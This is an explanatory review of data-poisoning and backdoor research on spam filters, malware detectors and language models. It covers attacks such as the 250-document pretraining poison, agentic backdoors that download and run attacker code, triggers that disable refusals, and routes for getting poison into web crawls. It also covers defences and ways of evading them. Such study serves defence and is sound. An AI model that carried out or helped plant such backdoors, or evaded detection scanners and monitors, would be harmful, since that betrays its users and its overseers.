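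Nelson's group also used the same arithmetic in focused attacks, which stopped victims from receiving specific emails. For example, an attacker who can guess the wording of a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing the same product names and technical terms, so that the filter learns to associate them with spam. Users will notice a dictionary attack because it makes the whole filter useless and their mail disappears, but they may not notice a focused attack that blocks one message they didn't know to expect.

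### A malware detector with one hidden gap

An attacker who wants to get malware past a detector benefits most if the detector still works normally on everyone else's files. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) built backdoors that preserve this normal behavior.

The attack enters through shared threat-intelligence platforms. A good commercial detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so security companies get many of them from these platforms. Antivirus engines supply the labels, and the attacker cannot control what they report. The attacker therefore takes harmless programs, gives each the same watermark (a chosen combination of file properties) and submits them. The engines correctly label them as harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the watermark as a sign of a harmless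 file, and the attacker then adds the watermark to malware.

If $F$ is the detector that clean training would have produced and $F_b$ is the backdoored one, the attacker wants

$$F_b(x) = F(x), \qquad F(x') = 1, \qquad F_b(x') = 0$$

where $x$ is any ordinary file, $x'$ is malware with the watermark, 1 means malicious and 0 means harmless. The first condition keeps the attack hidden, and the other two make it useful.

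Severi and colleagues chose the watermark with a tool that estimates how strongly each property of a file pushes the detector towards classifying it as malicious or harmless. They tested the attack on several kinds of model that detect malicious Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and report high success rates in several scenarios. They also wrote a program that adds the watermark to Windows software without breaking it. The poisoned files were hard to identify because harmless software varies so much. This attack takes more preparation than evasion, but one watermark can then get many pieces of malware past many detectors.

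These detectors were trained on standard research datasets, so the experiments can't show how well a security company's own checks would have caught the poisoned files. It is still plausible that an outsider could poison a company's training data by submitting files. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are generally too cautious to let anyone else run their training, which makes this attack more likely than one by the kind of dishonest supplier Goldwasser and colleagues imagined.

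### How training creates a backdoor

A training algorithm repeatedly measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, so training on it strengthens the link between them. Clean examples can weaken the link, but mainly if they contain the trigger or something similar.

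Severi and colleagues describe the same process in terms of the boundary between harmless and malicious files. The poisoned files form a dense cluster, and the detector shifts its boundary to fit them. Nearby clean files limit this shift, so the attack works best where clean files are sparse or the detector has little evidence either way.

In the dictionary attack, every legitimate message that mentions an invoice counteracts the poison, so a company with more mail is harder to poison with a fixed number of messages. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in ordinary data, that data counteracts it much less, and adding more may do little to weaken it. The backdoor's success then probably depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data.

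Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger either, so a tester who suspects a backdoor has to guess what activates it. If the trigger were three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Earlier experiments on language models gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Poisoning therefore looked less practical as models and their training sets grew.

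Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they trained each version with three different random seeds.

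Souly and colleagues poisoned training data to make models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200.

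The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the model with 600 million parameters, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data, but this did not protect it.

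"Near-constant" is a slightly loose description of this result, because the tests at 100 and 250 documents would have come out the same if the smallest model had needed 110 and the largest 240. The runs with 500 poisoned documents give better evidence, because models of all sizes picked up the backdoor at about the same stage of training, and so after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

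The group then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate versions, and resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on, but it took more samples when they were packed densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so many poisoned samples in one batch are partly wasted. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge dataset would avoid this waste.

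### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning, developers adjust a trained model with a much smaller set of examples, including examples of refusing harmful requests. These refusals are a learned security control, and Souly and colleagues tried to plant a trigger that would switch them off. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless questions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned samples that paired a harmful question and a trigger with a compliant answer. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

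They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The backdoor that switched the language to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reviews earlier attacks on fine-tuning that also needed only tens of samples.

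The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number needed for an attack success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned samples came at the beginning of fine-tuning on Llama, enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

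The backdoor also faded during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but less. After the Pythia model had learned to switch languages, at least 1,700 more steps on clean data gradually reduced the attack success rate but did not reliably remove the backdoor. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about the cause. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

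Clean tests gave little sign of any of these backdoors. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, a poisoned one 75%, and one fine-tuned without any poison only 50%. Fine-tuning had damaged both fine-tuned models for reasons unrelated to the poison, and a company comparing their scores would have preferred the poisoned one.

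The pretraining experiments are limited mainly by the behaviours and model sizes they tested. Producing gibberish or changing language is easy to measure during pretraining, but few attackers would gain much from either. The largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the claim that 250 documents would poison one of those is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

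### Backdoors that survive later training

Two experiments from 2026 addressed that last question, on models smaller than Souly's largest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model, in three stages, to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The stages used example conversations, human preferences between answers, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

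They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would need to do nothing more once the agent was in use. The figures below are the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the clean training.

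| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues reply that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times, and the attacker only has to succeed once. That is reasonable for the file-path trigger, which the company's own staff would supply every day, but less convincing for a rare string that the attacker has to plant.

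The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary technical prose. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations reached only 3.2%, against 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but not a false belief. This makes defence harder, because a filter can detect text laid out as a conversation much more easily than a plausible technical note.

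Tests without the trigger also failed to reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was removed from the trigger prompts. Before the agent training, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

These results do not confirm that 250 documents would be enough for this kind of attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts for each. Training a model to take a useful action, and making that behavior survive later training, may require far more poisoned documents than training it to produce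 gibberish. These experiments do not show how the number required would change in a much larger model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker lasting effect. The poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company, such as an aircraft maker, over a competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave the favoured answer the higher probability 19 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest models kept less than 15%.

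The effect that remained after clean training grew with model size in one experiment and shrank in the other. This may be because the experiments planted different kinds of behaviour. Clean fine-tuning rarely affects a response to an unusual trigger, but it changes how a model answers questions in general, so it may more easily disturb a preference between two companies. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different model sizes, data and later training. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but Graf's results are a reason for some caution about that.

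### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

The researchers in all of these experiments put poisoned data directly into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set.

The first is to buy expired domains. Maintainers publish many large image collections only as lists of web addresses and captions, so a domain's new owner can change the images that later users download. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. That is around 40,000 images. To check that people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served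 no images, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.)

They also tested what an attacker could do with images bought this way. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained an image model on the result. They wanted to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify one particular harmless image as unsafe. This worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions, so had to choose images whose existing captions suited the purpose. Of all the experiments on web-scale data, this one comes closest to poisoning a guard model. Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, it makes the filter block something it should allow. The test did not cover making a filter pass a prohibited image.

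The second way exploits the timing of Wikipedia copies. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, whose editors usually remove vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic copies, which are made by going through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the permanent copy, even if an editor removes it from the live site soon afterwards. They estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, and a larger share in most of the other languages they examined. In practice, Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would prevent anyone from poisoning that many articles, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents would not have to.

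After Carlini's group contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most widely used download program can now check these hashes and reject images that don't match. This is a structural rule because it doesn't judge whether an image is malicious. It also rejects many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

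Hashes do not help with text that was malicious when a crawler first collected it. Language models now learn mostly from general web crawls, and many websites let visitors add text to their pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on a random web page would end up in training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that also passed the filters for format, language and quality used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying these gives

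$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 of them to place 250 comments. One who looked for pages with comments first would need only about 6,300, provided that the sites accepted the comments and the crawler came back to those pages. Neither number is out of reach for somebody with automated tools. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work, because crawlers of this type don't collect what the advertisements say.

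The estimate has weak points. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments a site's own spam protection would block. More importantly, 250 comments are not equivalent to the 250 documents in Souly's experiments, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents were many times longer and consisted largely of gibberish. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Plausible prose is therefore the poison most likely to reach the training data. In Hu's experiments, prose was also the most effective kind of poison, but at doses far above 250 documents.

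### Poisoning what a system looks up

Some attacks of this kind don't need access to training data. Many language-model systems search a store of documents before they answer, and some agents keep a memory of earlier tasks. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors in both. These attacks aren't strictly data poisoning, because the model's parameters stay the same and the malicious text takes effect only when the system retrieves it. The damage is also easier to repair than damage from poisoned training data, because an operator who finds the malicious entry can delete it without having to undo changes to the parameters.

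Hu and colleagues point out that attacks on an agent's memory or document store assume access that ordinary members of the public don't have. This is true when only staff can edit the store, but if a mail assistant saves notes on the messages it reads, anyone who can email the company may be able to write to its memory.

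## Experiments on defences against poisoned data

The attacks on training data succeeded against models trained on unchecked data. A company can check its data before training, limit how much any one example can influence the model, inspect the finished model, and retrain it if something is wrong. Each of these defences makes an attacker do extra work, but how much varies greatly.

### Checking where data came from

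After Carlini's study, dataset maintainers added cryptographic hashes, which stop an attacker from replacing a file once its hash is on record. The attacker now has to poison the file before anyone computes its hash. Severi's watermarked programs would pass such a check because the attacker submitted the original file and the company's copy matches it.

Records of who supplied each example are more useful here. If a company accepts at most five files from any one account, an attacker who wants to plant 250 needs 50 accounts. Accounts are easy to get, so the cap makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A company that finds one poisoned file can also use the records to look up everything else from the same source.

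### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues, whose dictionary attack made SpamBayes unusable, also tested a defence that measures how much each new message would harm the filter before letting the filter learn from it. They drew 20 messages at random for training and 50 others for testing. They trained the filter once on the 20 messages and once on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compared the errors on the test messages. They averaged the difference over five random draws and rejected any candidate that added too many errors.

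In a small experiment, this test caught every dictionary attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages when its threshold was set between the effects of the two groups. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter delivered correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in the test set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. An attacker who knows about the test could presumably spread the dictionary over many more messages, so that each does little harm.

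The defence failed against focused attacks, which target one particular email. That email hasn't arrived yet, so it isn't among the 50 test messages, and the poison has little effect on how the filter classifies those. The defence also needs five extra rounds of training per message. This is easy for a filter that counts words, but retraining a language model for every document in its training data would be infeasible.

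Nelson's group also tried keeping the poisoned messages and recalculating the filter's thresholds from the scores of half the training mail. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam. But with only 1% of the messages poisoned, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoor does not worsen a model's performance on ordinary inputs, so checking for worse performance on them will miss it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked instead for traces of poisoned examples inside the model. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes to the training data, labels them as birds and puts a small mark on each. The mark is the best evidence the network has that these pictures are "birds", so training amplifies the mark's effect on the network's internal representation (the list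 of numbers it computes for each picture). This separates the marked planes from the real birds in that representation, even if the mark is barely visible.

The defence has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the internal representations of its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most.
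4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of example $x_i$ and $\bar R$ is the average for its label, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Tran and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. Before the defence, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images in their main results. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst of these cases, 57 of the 250 poisoned images escaped removal, too few to reinstall the backdoor. The defender doesn't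 know which label the attacker chose, so the procedure removes images from all ten. Most of the removed images are harmless, but accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

The proof behind the method shows when to expect trouble. It guarantees that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the variance of each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. At a share of 5% the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart. At 1% the distance is about 24, and at 0.1% it is about 77. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the groups are closer. But a smaller share of poison is harder to separate, and it may be all the attacker needs.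 *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors in models of source code that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

An attacker can also avoid the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that had no visible trigger and closely resembled clean images of the target class in the network's representation. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and set the defence to flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half.

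### Poison built to pass the filter

Many other filters also remove examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them. These removed examples that were

- far from the average of their class,
- far from that average along the line between the two classes,
- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data,
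- outside the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- far from their nearest neighbours.

All the older attacks the researchers tried failed against these filters. They then designed poisoned examples to get past the filters. To evade the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker places several poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours. Other filters rely on averages, which a few examples hardly change. Against these, the attacker searches for the most damaging examples that stay within the filter's limit. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a linear spam classifier trained on Enron email rose from 3% to 24% despite the filters. On film reviews, the error in judging whether a review was positive rose from 12% to 29%.

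For this amount of poison, Kearns and Li's bound means only that no defence can guarantee an error below 3%. A much better defence may therefore be possible for Enron email, though the bound doesn't prove that one exists.

The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test messages, much of which an outsider emailing a company would have to guess. They also had the advantage of attacking linear classifiers and fully automatic filters. Koh and colleagues note that a human expert might still find some of the poisoned data odd. Even so, the filters had looked effective only because older attacks were not designed to evade them.

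Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model with whatever methods are available. A company that keeps its training data can scan it again when better filters appear, although this helps less if the model is already in use. Searching the data for a known trigger may also find nothing. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned to give chosen answers to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

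### Limiting the influence of each example

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of poisoned examples that remain in the training data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several approaches, including heavy random alteration of the training examples, added noise, and a cap on how much an example can change the model's parameters. The cap means an attacker must supply more examples, but it also slows learning from rare legitimate ones.

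Developers often use regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters and so limits the effect of any single example. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation can make a classifier easier to poison, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples. Instead of fitting them as exceptions, as a more flexible model can, it may have to shift its decision boundary for all inputs.

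Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove a limit on how much poisoned data can affect partition voting. The method divides the training data into $k$ groups, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move other people's examples by adding new ones. Each added example therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

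Suppose 50 models judge an email, and 35 vote "spam" and 15 "legitimate". Each vote that the attacker turns reduces the lead by two. After nine poisoned examples the count is at worst 26 to 24, so the decision stands. A tenth could produce a tie, which the system settles by a fixed order of the labels. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the decision survives any number of added or deleted examples up to

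$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts twice, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the attacker has to poison the training data to install them.

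Providing the guarantee lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the number of poisoned examples at which the method is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples survived |
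|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, even 50 models reach only 70% accuracy, compared with about 93% for a single network of a different design that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data. Going from 50 models to 250 also weakened the protection, because weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winning class's lead in votes.

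An attacker who can only change labels is easier to stop, because every model can learn general features from all the images and needs only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and the classifications of half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. This version of the defence doesn't cover clean-label poisoning.

Voting among separately trained models is impractical as a defence for large language models. To guarantee that a decision survives 250 poisoned documents, which were enough in Souly's experiments, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes. That takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. If they split the 260 billion tokens used for Souly's largest model, each would get 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared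 with 13 billion in the original. Training 500 models of the original size on separate data would take 130 trillion tokens, and every reply would require running all 500. Voting also needs a short list of possible answers, and models that write free text will rarely produce the same sentence.

Better versions of the method are unlikely to close a gap this large. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each group of data to help train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original method and this improved version are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if they use the learner that needs the least data. That argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

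The proof is also pessimistic, since it assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. In Souly's experiments, even 100 documents failed to install a backdoor. An attacker who spread 250 documents over 500 models would put at most one in each and would probably achieve very little. The method could be practical for a guard model, which only has to choose between "allow" and "block". A company could divide its fine-tuning examples among 50 copies of the same pretrained model and let them vote. The guarantee would then cover poison in the fine-tuning data but not in the shared pretrained model.

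### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Trying every possible phrase would take too long, so the method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) starts with a response that an attacker might want and searches for short sequences of tokens that push the model towards it. If one sequence does this far more strongly than any sequence found for other responses, the model probably has a backdoor. Recovering part of the trigger may be enough to detect the backdoor.

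Longer triggers are harder to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several methods of searching for triggers in text classifiers. Most of the older methods found a one-token trigger only for some models and datasets, and they fell further behind the paper's own method when the trigger had three tokens.

Microsoft announced a different approach in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Its scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned data they were trained on. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it doesn't retrain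 the model. It recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and it offers no formal guarantee.

The method suits fixed phrases best. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a backdoor triggered by a kind of content, messages expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling step, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that an attacker could respond by using a topic or situation as the trigger instead of a phrase. Hu's file-path trigger was already partly of this kind, since any path containing the company's name would activate it.

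Another method examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method detected every backdoored model in its tests. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. The original false-positive rate was measured on models that all shared one training recipe. After a correction for the overall size of the parameter changes, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

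Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that flagged 39% of clean models would still pass all six about one time in twenty. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, used ten poisoned and ten clean models of each design in its language-model tests, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The poisoned share is presumably far lower in a public collection, so the base-rate problem applies there too. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that catches every backdoor and flags 2% of clean models will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's team says its scanner has a low false-positive rate, but if backdoors are this rare, even 2% would be too high.

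A company can also monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to act. On deliberately backdoored test models, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. Given one input that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, a probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. An attacker who controls training and knows about the probe might be able to train the model to avoid it, but this would be much harder for someone who can only contribute documents.

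### Training a backdoor out

Training language models to refuse harmful requests and behave well may not remove backdoors. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, was an early warning of this. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, although the researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Souly's group also cites a 2024 study by Zhang and others, in which a gibberish-producing backdoor planted during pretraining survived two common kinds of later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Souly's group considered these earlier findings inconclusive. In Hu's 2026 experiments, the file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training, which makes persistence look more likely, at least for heavily poisoned models.

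Training aimed at a backdoor works better against it than ordinary safety training. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, corrective examples substantially weakened a backdoor, but the researchers knew both its trigger and the behaviour it caused. Developers without that knowledge can disturb the model's internal activity during training and teach it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version of this method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

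A company that recovers one trigger and adds it to a list of blocked phrases could leave others working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored models. By contrast, similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate Souly's backdoors. The difference probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, which the company won't know.

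Removing a backdoor from the model's internals presents a similar difficulty. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when the input contained a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, though removing certain other features suppressed it. A defender who disables the features that activate in response to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

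### What a repair costs

When a written rule blocks legitimate mail, an administrator can change or delete it. The change takes effect at once and can be checked with a few test messages. Deleting a rule also lets through any bad mail it used to catch, but that is fairly easy to check too. Repair takes longer if nobody notices the fault, and a malicious rule that lets one sender through may go unnoticed among thousands of others for years.

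A company with a poisoned language model has to notice the problem, find the poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, and then undo their effect. Deleting the documents from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without them, as Tran's procedure does. Retraining is extremely expensive for a large language model, though it is cheap for a network that classifies small images. Corrective training costs far less, but afterwards the company can test only the triggers it knows about.

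Rolling back to an earlier version avoids retraining if the company has kept old versions and knows when the poison arrived. But the model loses everything it has learned since that version, which for a spam filter includes how to recognise the latest spam. An attacker who expects a rollback can plant a backdoor and leave it unused until every saved version contains it.

Some learned controls are nearly as easy to repair as rules. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so once the company has identified a poisoned message, it can subtract that message from the counts and get exactly the filter it would have had without the message. Partition voting also makes repair easier, because a poisoned example affects only one model. With 50 models, the company has to retrain on only about 2% of the data. In both cases, the company must first find the poisoned example, which can be hard, as Nelson's focused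 attacks and the hidden-trigger images show.

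## Experiments that craft inputs against learned controls

Clean training data does not protect a learned control from inputs crafted after training. A spam filter trained on perfectly labelled mail still has to classify messages from strangers, some of whom write to evade it.

### Evasion as a search

Evasion starts from an input that the control blocks, such as a spam message, and looks for the cheapest change that gets it through. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, gave this search a formal version in 2005. They assign each feature $i$ a cost $a_i$, the price of changing it by one unit from the original message $x$. If the filter gives a message the score $f$ and blocks it at or above a threshold $\theta$, the attacker wants

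$$\min_{x'} \sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < \theta$$

The costs are a rough substitute for the requirement that the altered input still do its job, which is hard to write as a formula. A spammer who deletes the product's name gets past the filter but sells nothing. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on a chatbot with a guard model as successful only if the guard lets it through and the chatbot still produces the harmful content. An experiment that checks only the guard can overstate the danger, because some changes that fool the guard also spoil the attack.

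How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient and learn at once which way to push every feature. An attacker who sees only scores can try changes one at a time and keep those that lower the score. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns much less, because a message far above the threshold stays blocked after almost any small change.

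### Spam with harmless words added

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much an attacker gains from seeing a filter's verdicts. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The first was a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the second was a maximum entropy filter, which fits all its weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both are linear classifiers, so a spammer can offset words that indicate spam by adding words that indicate legitimate mail.

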